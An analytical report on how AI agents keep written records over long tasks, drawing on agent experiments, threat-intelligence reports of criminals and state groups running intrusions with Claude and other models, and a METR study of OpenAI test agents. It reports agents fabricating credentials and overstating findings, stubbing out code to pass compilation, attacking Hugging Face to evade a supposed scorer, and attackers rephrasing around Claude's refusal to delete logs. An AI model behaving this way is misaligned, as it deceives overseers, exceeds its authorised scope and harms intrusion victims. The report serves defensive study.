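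A later experiment put one agent in charge of a kiosk in a newspaper's offices, with a second agent as its chief executive and $1,000 to start. According to Futurism, the business was ruined after buying a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. A perfect record of these purchases would not have prevented the failure.

The AI Village is a public project in which several agents pursue shared goals for weeks, which is closer to the length of a long intrusion. The agents depend on written memory, so one agent's false claim can enter its own notes and spread to the others. Because the project has no comparison group of agents without written memory, it can provide examples of failures but can't show how often memory causes or prevents them.

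### Porting Bun in 11 days

A programming project was much more successful. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript and that Claude Code depends on, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig. The work took 11 days in May 2026 and about 50 workflows, most of which repeated a cycle of writing, review and correction. At times, 64 copies of Claude worked at once. He estimates that a small team of engineers would have needed a full year.

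No agent had to remember much. Before the translation began, Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express typical Zig code in Rust, and Claude wrote the results into a guide. Other agents worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in the computer's memory and recorded that in a table. The agents that wrote the code followed the guide and the table. Two more agents then reviewed each change. They were told to assume the change was wrong and saw only the change, not the writer's reasoning, so they were less likely to share the writer's mistaken beliefs.

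The list of remaining work came from compiler errors and failing tests. The compiler, which turns code into a form a computer can run, reported about 16,000 errors, and the workflow divided them among the agents. The agents then used Bun's existing tests, which contain about a million checks and work with either language. In two days the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. An agent that started on day 10 could run a test to see what was broken without knowing what had happened on day 2.

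The agents still made mistakes. Within about two minutes of starting the full translation, some were interfering with one another's changes. When they had to make all the code compile, they replaced difficult functions with placeholders. Sumner fixed such problems by changing the instructions in the workflow, so later agents received the new rules directly instead of relying on an earlier agent's summary. He spent most of the 11 days monitoring the output.

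Sumner works for Anthropic and was describing its product, but outsiders can check part of his account. Willison (2026) examined his own installation of Claude Code and found evidence that it contained the unreleased new version of Bun.

The project suited agents without persistent memory because the code served as their shared record. They could reread it at any time without changing it, and they could compare it with the old version. If a note conflicted with the code, the note was wrong. The tests could also expose a false claim of success, at least for the behaviour they covered.

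### METR's time horizon

METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, has the best-known measure of how long a task they can handle, called the time horizon. *The Agent Board* (2026) describes it as the length of task, measured by the time a human expert would need, at which a model succeeds with a given reliability. METR estimates how long each task takes a person, records which tasks a model completes and fits a curve to the results. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time.

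METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a 50% horizon of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May, METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take a person that long. Even if a model solved all five, its true success rate on such tasks could be as low as 55%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A campaign that would take a skilled person weeks of work is far longer than these tasks can reliably measure.

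An agent may also finish a 16-hour task much faster than a person would, so the task's length doesn't show how long the agent worked. Token counts are no better as a measure of elapsed time. In Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, another set of tasks that *The Agent Board* describes, the average run used 9.8 million tokens in 89 minutes. Such a run can strain an agent's context window, but it is too short for most passwords to expire.

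### What carries over to intrusions

Some parts of an intrusion resemble the Bun project. Once an intruder has copied a company's documents or source code, agents can study the copies for days without defenders seeing them do it. The copies don't change, and the agents can reread them at any time. Written records should work well for this, although there may be no test to show when an answer is right.

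An agent working inside the live network has few of these advantages, since every new look may raise an alarm and administrators keep changing the network. The scores that Salle and colleagues measured after repeated compaction therefore probably overstate how well agents would do in intrusions, because their agents could recover lost details from their own files at no risk.

Agents used for intrusions probably forget rules as much as programming agents do, with worse consequences for the user. Somebody can reject a program if the agent forgot a rule while writing it, but if an intruder's agent forgets to stay away from a closely watched server, the defenders may find the agent the same day. Defenders can't count on this weakness, though, since a harness can repeat the rules in every session, as the Bun workflows did.

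The silent changes found in the document tests are mainly a risk for an agent that regularly rewrites its notes. Better notes would do little to fix the bad planning in the vending experiments, and an agent that plans that badly could waste months of access.

Sumner watched over the Bun port for most of its 11 days, and Andon Labs' staff kept intervening in their shops, so neither case shows how long the agents would have stayed on course alone. A criminal group can also supervise its agents, so the Bun port is better evidence about intrusions that a person directs with agents' help than about intrusions that agents run alone for weeks.

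## What AI providers report about campaign records

Companies that run AI models for customers can see part of some real intrusions, because the intruders' instructions and the models' replies pass through the companies' systems. Anthropic and Google publish accounts of such cases mainly to warn defenders, so they mention external records only in passing.

### GTG-2002's instruction file

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data and demand ransoms for not releasing it. Anthropic calls the criminal GTG-2002 (GTG stands for Generative Threat Group). The operation may have affected at least 17 organisations in one month, including healthcare providers and emergency services. Most ransom demands were between $75,000 and $500,000.

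The criminal stored instructions in a file that Claude Code reads for guidance. The file contained preferred attack methods, rules for ranking targets and a cover story about authorised security testing. Claude therefore had the same background in every interaction, but it still made many tactical and strategic decisions itself.

A file like this avoids a weakness that Salle and colleagues found in programming agents, whose summaries often dropped rules. But the file seems to have been about how to attack networks in general. Claude also kept track of the credentials it stole from each victim, but Anthropic doesn't say where.

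The report includes an example session summary that lists abandoned targets, the current focus and the final goal. Anthropic simulated this example, so it can't show what the real summaries left out.

Seventeen victims in a month is about one every two days, though some attacks may have overlapped. The ransom notes set deadlines of 48 to 72 hours. At that pace, the criminal probably didn't need to remember much about any one network for more than a week or two.

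### GTG-1002's files and approvals

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a better organised operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025. Anthropic attributes it to GTG-1002, a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

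A human operator began by entering a target. The group's software then divided the attack into small tasks and assigned them to separate copies of Claude. It tracked the attack's state, kept each target's context separate, determined when to start the next phase and combined results from several sessions. A copy of Claude that saw only its own task could hardly notice a conflict with another copy's findings, so the software or a later session would have had to catch it.

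Claude also wrote structured text files listing the services it had discovered, the credentials and data it had stolen, the techniques it had used and the progress of the attack. Anthropic doesn't mention plans among the contents, perhaps because people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Anthropic also doesn't say whether the progress notes included failed attempts.

According to Anthropic, Claude kept the context of a campaign across sessions "spanning multiple days", so operators didn't have to reconstruct the campaign's progress by hand. The campaign files also helped operators hand work to one another and resume after interruptions. This is good evidence that written records can help sustain a real intrusion over several days. Anthropic describes the handoffs as seamless but doesn't report how often a new session repeated work or missed something in the files.

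The group apparently passed its access to other teams after collecting the intelligence it wanted. Anthropic doesn't say whether those teams received the files or used AI. If some of these intrusions went on for months, people, or agents running on another company's model, may have done the work in the later months.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. The operators decided when to move from exploring a network to attacking it, whether to use stolen credentials to go further, and which data to take. In one example, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding a weakness, preparing an attack and carrying it out, while a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude worked on a database for 2 to 6 hours and a person reviewed the results for 5 to 20 minutes.

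Anthropic based its estimate on the pace of the work, the number of requests and patterns of activity, but didn't explain the calculation. If it mostly counted requests, thousands of routine scans could outweigh the few decisions the campaign depended on.

The operators could also remember the campaign themselves. An operator who approved an attack on Monday could recall the reason on Thursday and correct the agent if its files were wrong, so the case doesn't show how well the files would have worked without the operators.

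### Credentials that didn't work

Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up. It reported having credentials that didn't work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The operators had to check everything it reported, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

A made-up credential makes the record inconsistent with the network from the moment the agent writes it down, unlike a stale entry, which was once correct. The damage may not appear until several sessions later.

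Suppose that on day 2 an agent records a made-up administrator password for a database server. On day 3, in a new session, the agent reads the entry, plans its next steps around that server and stops looking for another way in. On day 5, in another session, it tries the password and fails. The failure could mean that the victim changed the password, that the account is locked or that the password never worked. If the agent wrongly assumes that the victim changed it, it may also conclude that the defenders have noticed the intrusion, and stay quiet for a week.

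The longer an agent waits to test an entry, the harder a failure is to interpret. Suppose a record contains 100 credentials, of which 10 are made up and 18 have expired. If the agent tests them all, 28 will fail, and only 10 of those failures (about 36%) will be made-up entries. If the agent had tested each credential as soon as it recorded it, before any had expired, only the made-up ones would have failed.

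Testing early also risks alerting the defenders. If each failed login has a 2% chance of doing so, the 10 early failures have an 18% chance of causing at least one alert. The agent could avoid many of these tests by saving the tool output where it found each credential, since a made-up credential would have no such output.

The newer PentestGPT has a check of this kind, because its controller accepts only exact passages from real tool output. But it wouldn't catch an exaggeration. If an agent records a public document as secret, the document is real and only the assessment is wrong. Later sessions could spend days following it up before anyone noticed.

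A person who approves the use of stolen credentials has the same problem if they can read only the agent's own summary. Five minutes may be enough to spot an odd plan, but not to find one invented password in a list of 50.

Anthropic doesn't say how many credentials were false. It says that Claude "frequently" overstated findings and "occasionally" fabricated data, which suggests that overstatement was more common, but it gives no rate for either. The campaign took place in 2025, and newer models may make fewer of these errors.

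### Campaign memory in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Its clearest description of a campaign record concerns GTG-10007, a group of Chinese-speaking operators who probably lived in Changsha. The group targeted about 50 organisations, including companies and government agencies.

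GTG-10007 saved its target lists, stolen credentials, standing instructions and "engagement state", which presumably means how far each attack had got. A new session could use this record to resume the campaign. Within a session, a lead agent often divided the work among many other agents running in parallel.

The group also had a scanning system that saved the findings of each round and used them to expand the list of targets for the next. Errors in those findings could affect later rounds. For example, if the system wrongly recorded that a server belonged to a ministry, it might spend the next round looking for related servers that had nothing to do with the ministry. Anthropic doesn't report whether this happened.

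Some of the group's agents kept working while the operators were away, but much of this work was outside the victims' networks. Some agents searched copies of security products in the group's lab for flaws. One such effort on network appliances found more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month. Another 13 agents collected material from websites on a schedule.

The lab, like the Bun port, offered good conditions for written records. Anthropic says the operators took part in intrusions themselves, so the continuous research is weak evidence that agents could have run a live intrusion alone for as long.

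GTG-20006, a Russian espionage actor, relied more on saved procedures. It stored its workflows as "skills", which are reusable instructions for Claude Code, and the human operator stepped in mainly to improve them. The actor targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Anthropic considers the activity consistent with public reporting on the group Midnight Blizzard.

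The GTG-20006 case bears on Patel's claim that an agent can't build up new skills by passing itself notes. The actor's written procedures improved over time, but a person made many of the improvements. Agents did revise the actor's malware on their own whenever security products detected it. That task had a clear test of success, unlike judging whether an administrator has become suspicious.

The actor also used scheduled jobs to copy data from victims' cloud storage and renew stolen access tokens, which are temporary digital passes to an account (unrelated to the tokens that measure text). If a job renews a token before it expires, the entry "access works" stays true without a model having to track the expiry date. An ordinary program with a timer can do this, but it can't stop the victim from cancelling the access and may not identify why a renewal failed.

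The same report describes GTG-50029, a single French-speaking hacktivist who attacked European political parties, media and think-tanks in spring 2026. The campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen API keys, codes that let a program use a company's AI model and charge the use to the key's owner. Anthropic counts 42 tracked targets and says the hacktivist got into at least 14 of them.

The hacktivist's software rotated among several keys. A stolen key can stop working at any time, so a campaign like this would need to keep its records outside the keys' accounts. But Anthropic doesn't describe the records, and "tracked" could refer to either the hacktivist's own list or Anthropic's count.

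Records can also last without much updating. Anthropic's September report describes influence operations that reused files of political doctrine almost word for word across hundreds of sessions. Instructions can stay intact across that many sessions if the harness supplies the same file each time. A network map is harder to maintain because the agent has to keep changing it.

### Checking before saving

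Some actors in 2026 built checks into their record-keeping. GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal, kept a file for each target, setting out what to attack. Agents explored the target and reported their findings. The workflow tested whether each finding gave working access, added only those that did to a growing report, and then moved on to the next target.

Anthropic found that suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it, tested stolen keys and logins before using or reselling them. GTG-10007 told the agents that looked for software flaws to provide evidence for their findings.

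Testing entries before saving them would have kept GTG-1002's false credentials out of the record. But a test shows only that an entry was true at the time, so an agent that returns a month later may have to test it again. Anthropic doesn't report how many findings failed these tests. That number would give a first estimate of how often agents make false claims during real intrusions.

### What Google has found

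Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) reports that a suspected China-linked actor used a dated graph while targeting a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. The actor combined Hexstrike, a program that lets AI agents run security tools, with Graphiti, which provided the graph. The graph kept a persistent record of the attack surface, the parts of an organisation's systems that an attacker could try to enter, so the agent could choose its next reconnaissance tool without waiting for a person.

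Google doesn't say how long the activity lasted or whether the actor got in. The graph may have contained only information visible from outside, with no stolen credentials or internal maps. So the case shows that an attacker chose this kind of memory, but not whether it worked better than a text file would have.

Google's next report, published in September, describes a suspected criminal who broke into an organisation's cloud systems and used agents to plan, build and run a large credential theft from there, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). The campaign took less than six hours and compromised thousands of third-party credentials. CyberInsider explains that the agents used text files as playbooks, which let them manage scans and fix errors without constant human input. In such a short campaign, however, the agents'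 notes had little time to go out of date.

Google also discovered an exposed server that ran a system called Recon. The server contained instruction and knowledge files for agents, and a directory named "memory". Soon afterwards, Recon became a dashboard for organising and validating, in real time, more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including keys for cloud and AI services.

Continuous validation deals directly with stale entries, because the system tests whether an old key still works. The risk of detection is probably lower with keys from many owners than with thousands of logins to one company. An owner who notices one failed attempt may learn nothing about the other keys, while a company that sees thousands of failures in its own network has good reason to investigate.

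The "memory" directory is weaker evidence. It suggests that Recon's developers wanted agents to save information between sessions, but not that the agents later read it. In tests by Peng and colleagues, one agent often wrote notes but almost never opened them.

As of September, Google had not seen attackers use fully autonomous pipelines against real targets. One China-linked group had tried to design and build a system that would observe a target and choose its own actions, but had not succeeded.

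By November, Google had seen attackers use automation to find and exploit flaws without a human in the loop. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes the evidence, an exposed server with a system called exploit_agent. The system compares popular web applications before and after a security fix, looks for the flaw that was fixed, then writes and runs an attack. Victim data suggest its operator was interested in French media, entertainment and education sites.

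This kind of attack needs little memory of the victim. The system can start with a newly published fix and try the same flaw on many sites without knowing what happened in any of their networks last month. A system can therefore be fully autonomous in this part of an intrusion without being able to manage a long one. The server also held scripts for removing other attackers' backdoors, so a rival can make an intruder's record of a working way in outdated even if the victim has noticed nothing.

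The same report says criminals and suspected Chinese espionage groups used open-source agent frameworks during live intrusions. On 13 November, the FBI warned about one of these frameworks, ARTEX, which attackers had used since at least August. Google finds that the frameworks currently "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces that help defenders detect them. This would be a bigger problem for an espionage campaign that has to stay hidden for months than for a criminal who needs only a few hours.

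Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* quotes John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, as saying that attackers are mostly exploiting known problems faster and on a larger scale. This supports the view that attackers' speed has improved more than their ability to manage long intrusions, at least in the cases Google has seen.

False claims were still a problem in November, but this time for defenders. After the developers of the programming language PHP fixed two flaws in October, hundreds of supposed exploits that didn't work appeared online, and security researchers had to check each one. Attackers who save such exploits for later would have to check them too.

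### Hours, days and a month

The periods in these reports measure different things. Some refer to one attack, while others cover a series of attacks on many victims.

| Case | Reported period | What happened in that time |
|---|---|---|
| ShinyHunters affiliates | About 3 hours | From one stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems |
| Google's credential-theft case | Under 6 hours | Planning, building and running the campaign |
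| ShinyHunters affiliates | About 34 hours | Theft of login data for more than 40 organisations |
| GTG-50020 | About 4 days | Attacks on roughly 30 AI companies |
| GTG-1002 | Several days | Claude kept the context of a campaign across sessions |
| ShinyHunters affiliates | About 3 weeks | Attacks on several organisations with one stolen AI key |
| GTG-2002 | 1 month | Attacks that may have affected at least 17 organisations |
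| GTG-50029 | 1 month | Attacks on 42 targets with stolen AI keys |

None of the longer periods is how long an agent spent in a single network. If GTG-50029 had attacked its 42 targets one after another, it would have spent less than a day on each, on average. It probably worked on several at once, so some intrusions may have lasted much longer, but Anthropic doesn't say how long each one lasted.

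GTG-50020's four-day campaign also required less memory than one might expect from the number of targets. The actor repeated an approach that had worked once, with small changes, against about 30 companies. The agents needed to keep a record of the method, and perhaps a short file on each company, but not 30 detailed network maps.

Anthropic says the most autonomous operations ran with little human input or supervision "for hours or days at a time". It places GTG-50029 in this group, so even that month-long campaign isn't evidence of a month of unattended work. People remained heavily involved in choosing targets, reviewing results and making money from them. In several of the most serious intrusions, a person directed every step.

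A person who returns every few days can make up for much of the state an agent loses. They can delete an incorrect password from its records, remind it of the goal or tell it to abandon an unpromising approach. If these visits happened between most sessions, the agent would have had to rely on its records alone for only a few days at a time, however long the campaign lasted.

GTG-10007's collection agents and GTG-20006's token renewals ran on schedules without a person. Anthropic doesn't say how long either ran. Both repeated fixed tasks, which need much less operational state than deciding where to go next in an unfamiliar network.

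### Why longer campaigns may be missing

AI providers can report only what they detect, and a ban usually ends their view of a campaign, so a lack of long cases in their reports is weak evidence that agents can't manage long campaigns. As a hypothetical example, suppose a provider has a 5% chance each day of noticing a campaign and banning its accounts. Half of all campaigns would be banned within 14 days, and only about 0.2% would last 122 days, even if the agents kept perfect records. With a daily chance of 1%, about 29% would last that long.

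Detection may also depend on how attackers behave. Anthropic says GTG-1002's sustained activity eventually triggered detection. The group sent several requests per second at its peak. An attacker who used an agent for ten minutes a week would produce far less activity and might go unnoticed.

An intruder can also hide activity from a provider by changing models. The exploit_agent system was connected to several commercial and local models, and GTG-50029 compared findings from different models. Gizmodo's *Silicon Valley’s AI Agent Push Has Been Paying Off—for Cybercriminals* describes a China-linked espionage group, UNC6508, that ran an open model inside its victims' cloud systems, where no AI company would see the conversations. If a group changed providers every few weeks and took its notes along, the campaign might look short to each provider.

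Google sees somewhat more than a company that can observe only its own model. It draws on Mandiant's incident investigations, and the September report also covers other companies' tools, according to Google Cloud's *Threat Intelligence* page. But its investigators depend on a victim asking for help or an attacker leaving a server exposed.

Anthropic says it chose notable and new examples for its September report, so the published cases aren't a random sample either. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers a larger set of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned over one year, selected because there was enough detail to classify the attackers' methods.

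Of the 832 accounts, 69% used AI to develop tools such as malware. Only 54 (6.5%) used it to move between machines inside a network, the stage where credentials and a network map matter most. The low number doesn't show that agents are bad at this, because the intruders may have moved through networks without AI or may never have got in.

Guru and colleagues also found that GTG-1002 used 30 types of technique, about as many as dozens of actors with a medium risk score. It differed from those actors in using software to link the steps. The researchers classified the actors' behaviour with ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attack techniques that has no category for this kind of coordination. Their 13,873 observations therefore can't show how many actors kept campaign records or how well those records worked.

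### What outsiders can check

Few outsiders can check the claims about records. MITRE, which maintains ATT&CK, has an entry on GTG-1002 that mentions persistent operational state and detailed documentation of the attack. But almost every item in the entry cites the same reference, so it repeats the account without confirming it. Guru, Moix and Klein used Anthropic's own data and published their analysis on an Anthropic site.

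Part of the GTG-20006 case has a second source. In July 2026, Microsoft published a report on the method the actor used to steal data and deliver malware through hotel networks. But Anthropic doesn't cite that report as evidence about the skills and scheduled jobs.

Anthropic could probably measure some of the errors, because harnesses send notes to the model as text. The same transcript may contain a note listing a password as valid and, in the next tool output, a failed login. Investigators could count how many recorded credentials failed on first use and how often a new session repeated a task that an earlier one had finished, but none of the reports gives either count. These counts would leave out any notes that the harness never sent to Claude, including those that an agent should have opened and didn't.

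## Campaigns reconstructed from recovered files and logs

Attackers sometimes leave their files where other people can find them. In early 2026, investigators used such files to reconstruct two long campaigns, one against firewalls around the world and one against Mexican government bodies. Later that year, OpenAI let outside researchers read the messages of its own agents, which had attacked the company Hugging Face during a test. In all three cases, outsiders could see what the records contained and some of their flaws.

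### Plans and notes on the FortiGate actor's server

Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking criminal or small group broke into more than 600 of Fortinet's FortiGate firewalls in more than 55 countries. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), a post by Amazon's threat intelligence team, describes the campaign using files from the actor's publicly accessible server. The actor got in through exposed login pages with weak passwords.

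The campaign may have lasted longer than these 39 days. Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Cyber Threat Actor Uses GenAI to Compromise Fortinet Firewalls* reports that the dates match Amazon's first and last sightings of the actor's servers, and that the post appeared on 20 February. Ampcus Cyber's *AI-Powered Hacker Compromises 600+ FortiGate Devices Worldwide* dates an earlier phase, which used different software, to December 2025.

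The actor rarely stayed with one victim for long. It compromised six hundred devices in 39 days, or about 15 a day. AWS calls the work inside victims' networks shallow, although the actor stole the complete credential databases of several organisations.

The server held AI-written attack plans, stolen device configurations and the source code for the actor's tools. The plans gave step-by-step instructions, estimated how long the work would take and how likely it was to succeed, and arranged the tasks in trees by priority. They also cited academic research on AI hacking agents. AWS doesn't report how accurate the estimates were.

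The stolen configurations gave the actor a good start on a record, because they cont
ain passwords and a description of the network. These are two of the five kinds of operational state, and the actor had them before any model had explored anything. A configuration is probably also more accurate than a model's notes, at least on the day it is stolen.

Independent researchers examined the server and found how the actor fed results into later work. CyberInsider's *Hacker used AI to breach 600 FortiGate appliances across 55 countries* describes one batch of jobs covering 2,516 targets in 106 countries. Each job read a stolen configuration, tried to connect to the network, mapped it and passed the results to a program called ARXON. According to Assured (2026), ARXON sent this material to models such as DeepSeek and Claude, which wrote attack plans that ARXON then used to direct other tools. Ampcus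 Cyber adds that ARXON kept a persistent knowledge base of targets.

AWS doesn't mention ARXON or its knowledge base, so those details depend on the independent analysis. AWS also doesn't name the models. Risky Bulletin's *AI-driven hacking campaign breaches 600 Fortinet devices* credits two outside research groups with identifying them as Claude and DeepSeek.

This arrangement saves a person from copying findings from one step to the next, but it passes on mistakes just as easily. CyberInsider also mentions a settings file that let Claude run several attack tools without asking, using login details written into the file.

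In one handoff between models that AWS describes, the actor gave a second provider's model the complete internal map of a current victim, with host names, working credentials and services, and asked for a plan to get into systems that earlier attempts had failed to reach. The second model had no other information about the victim. AWS's list of what the actor submitted doesn't include failed attempts. If the actor left them out, the model may have recommended steps that had already failed.

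The actor's notes record failures and the reasons for them: the victim had fixed a flaw, a necessary port was closed, or an attack didn't work on that operating system. The final assessment for one victim described key systems as "well-protected" and listed "no vulnerable exploitation vectors".

A short summary easily drops details like these, but having them didn't help the actor much. AWS found that the actor couldn't fix a failed attack or think of a different approach, and moved on to easier targets when it met good defences. Lack of skill limited the actor more than lack of memory, as Greenblatt argued about agents in general. A list of what had already failed would be more useful to a spy with orders to get into a particular ministry, who would have to keep trying, than to a criminal with thousands of possible victims, who loses little by giving up on one.

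Notes about failures can also go out of date. A system with no known weakness in January may have one in March, and an agent that relied on the January assessment would not check the system again.

### The breach of Mexican government bodies

Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, says it found publicly accessible records of an attack on the Mexican government, including long conversations with Claude. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reports that the attacker claimed to be looking for flaws to collect a reward. Gambit published its findings in February 2026 and a technical report in April.

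VPN Central's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says* dates the breach from late December to mid-February, about seven weeks. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* gives two and a half months, and Particle's *Researchers*, a news aggregator's summary, gives one month. VPN Central's dates are probably the best because they come from the April report.

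Gambit's logs contain 1,088 prompts from the attacker and 5,317 commands that AI executed in 34 sessions on victims' systems, according to Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1 to Exfiltrate Hundreds of Millions of Mexican*. That averages 32 prompts and about 156 commands per session. If the sessions were spread evenly over seven weeks, one took place every day and a half. But Gambit may count each connection to a victim's systems as a session, in which case one session could include several separate conversations with Claude.

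The attacker also had a large written record. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 produced 2,597 structured reports. According to VPN Central, the attacker used OpenAI's service to analyse 305 internal servers. If all the reports were about these servers, there were about 8.5 per server on average. The record also included more than 400 scripts, which preserve a working procedure even when nobody remembers how it was developed.

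These counts don't show how context got from one session to the next. The reports would have been a natural way to carry it, but Claude may have seen only a few of them. At a hypothetical 1,000 tokens each, the reports would total 2.6 million tokens, so a person or program would have had to choose which ones to include in each session.

The human attacker contributed a lot. Particle mentions a detailed playbook that the attacker gave Claude, which would have served much like the instruction file in the GTG-2002 case. VPN Central says Claude carried out about 75% of the remote commands. But the attacker sent one prompt for roughly every five commands that AI executed, and so had many chances to supply anything Claude had lost. The breach is therefore good evidence that a person can run a campaign of several weeks with an AI agent, but much weaker evidence that the agent's files gave the campaign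 its continuity.

Claude objected to some requests, including one to delete logs, and Hackread says the attacker then rephrased them. The attacker could remember these objections for weeks but had no reason to mention them to Claude in a new session. A model without persistent memory can therefore lose its reasons for suspicion along with the facts the attacker wants it to keep.

Gambit is the only source for the detailed counts. Oasis Security's *Uncovering Claude-Assisted Attacks on Mexico* (2026) also draws on AI logs and stolen data from the attacker's servers, and finds extensive use of Claude. It supports Gambit's general account, but the two firms may have worked from the same files. Schneier, in *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government*, quotes a press report that Anthropic investigated Gambit's claims, stopped the activity and banned the accounts. VPN Central's reporter found no public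 post about the case on Anthropic's or OpenAI's websites.

Mexico's tax authority and electoral institute dismissed the reported breach, according to SC Media. OECD's *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* (2026) lists it as a real incident despite the denials, but the entry adds no new evidence. It relies on Gambit's report and expert analysis, and its explanation is labelled as AI-generated. Live Science describes a small group of attackers, while most other accounts describe one person.

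### A message board used by 1,200 agents

In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents, most of them running an unreleased research model, were supposed to be working separately on a hacking test, but they shared a message board for about five days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, and no person directed it.

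Two METR staff members and Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the board and about 1,300 transcripts. Some agents ran for days and others ended much sooner, so the board shows how knowledge passes from agents about to stop to agents that can continue.

The clearest handoff happened about ten hours after the first messages. A new agent announced that it had the same task as an older one and a much larger budget left. The older agent sent it a file with its findings and unfinished projects. After reading the file, the new agent decided not to inspect some source code because the older agent already had. The new agent became one of the board's main organisers. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, nine had received work that could be traced back to it.

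### A false belief that lasted for days

The older agent also passed on a mistake. The agents had worked out how to calculate the correct answer to any task, but they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained that way. They got this idea from a paper about the test, and their instructions also said that only the intended method would count. METR understands that OpenAI used no such check, so the agents could have submitted those answers.

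According to METR, most of the board's activity from the evening of 9 July until the attack came from large projects for getting around this imagined check. These projects led to the attack on Hugging Face, where the agents hoped to find information about the scorer.

A false entry survived for days among hundreds of agents because an agent that tested it normally couldn't report the result. Submitting an answer showed an agent how the scorer worked but also ended its run. An intruder has a similar problem when trying a password might set off an alarm. Some agents eventually gave up their own chances in order to send back information about the scorer, but none of what they learned corrected the false belief.

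Mistakes about things that many agents could observe didn't last as long. The agents' virtual machines occasionally restarted, and an early theory was that they were short of memory. The theory lost support after other agents reported restarts when memory wasn't short. One agent predicted when the next wave of restarts would come, and the others soon rejected its prediction. A later agent still made the same kind of forecast and persuaded others to hurry their plans, but no wave came at the time it had predicted.

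This suggests that several agents sharing one record can correct each other, but only about facts they can check independently. If they all rely on the same document or first report, having 1,200 of them doesn't help.

### Repeated work, damaged files and mistaken identity

The board sometimes prevented repeated work. One agent volunteered to try forcing a restart, which risked ending its run. When it didn't report back, the others waited about ten minutes, concluded that its run had ended and posted a warning not to repeat the test. They were right, since the agent's transcript ends just after the experiment.

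At other times, agents missed what was already on the board. On 9 July, one agent set up a mailbox, a place on the board for messages to a single agent, because the main list had become too long. No one used it. About five hours later, another agent had the same idea for the same reason. METR believes that this agent didn't know about the first mailbox, which was hard to find among everything else on the board. The main organiser also complained of "too many duplicate efforts", but METR doesn't say what share of the work was duplicated.

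Agents could also use the board to recover work they no longer remembered doing. A restart could return an agent's memory to an earlier point, but the agent's messages stayed on the board, and some agents saved backups of their notes there.

The agents sent files in many small pieces, and many of the files were damaged. METR identified 5,855 files and could decode 4,489 (77%). Of the compressed archives, 23% were corrupted or incomplete, while all 120 plain text files were readable. Size may explain some of the difference, because a large archive has more pieces to lose. Losing one piece can also make a whole archive unusable, while the rest of a text file would usually still make sense.

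Agents also got in each other's way. They developed rules for shared resources, such as naming one owner who could make changes and asking the others to hold or object. In one case, an owner stopped responding after its file disappeared. A teammate announced that it would replace the file, waited for objections and then did so. The owner later returned and left the job to the teammate. In another case, an agent allowed only about 40 seconds for objections to a riskier plan, then took the silence as approval. Another agent found that somebody had changed its shared code even though it had asked everyone to leave it alone.

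On 13 July one agent accidentally posted under another's name and set off an action that nobody had intended. Some agents then began to sign their messages with cryptographic keys, so that others could verify that the same author wrote them. At least 19 agents posted keys, but they signed only 429 messages, fewer than 1% of the total. One agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature. A valid signature also doesn't show that a message is true, and the agent that passed on the false belief about the scorer did so without impersonating anyone.

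When Hugging Face locked the agents out that day, they interpreted the failures differently. One concluded its credential was invalid and told the others. Another got an error message, decided the service was overloaded, and waited for it to recover. The lockout was permanent, so an entry saying "temporarily unavailable" would have misled every later reader.

The attack had already slowed by then. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all 11 that METR's analysis had identified as the attack's main coordinators. The board and its messages remained, but activity dropped sharply, partly because so many agents were gone and partly because the attack had found nothing useful about the scorer. It is unclear whether a well-kept list of tasks would have let the remaining agents carry on. After METR's study period, another group of agents rediscovered the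 board and adopted the signing method, so at least some of the earlier agents' knowledge outlasted them.

### Length, human direction and visible errors

| | FortiGate campaign | Mexican government breach | Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported length | 39 days, perhaps longer | About 7 weeks | About 5 days on the board, the last 3 with the attack |
| Number of targets | More than 600 devices | 9 government bodies | 1 main target |
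| Human share | A person or small group requested plans and ran the tools, some of them automated | 1,088 prompts for 5,317 commands executed by AI | Nobody directed the attack |
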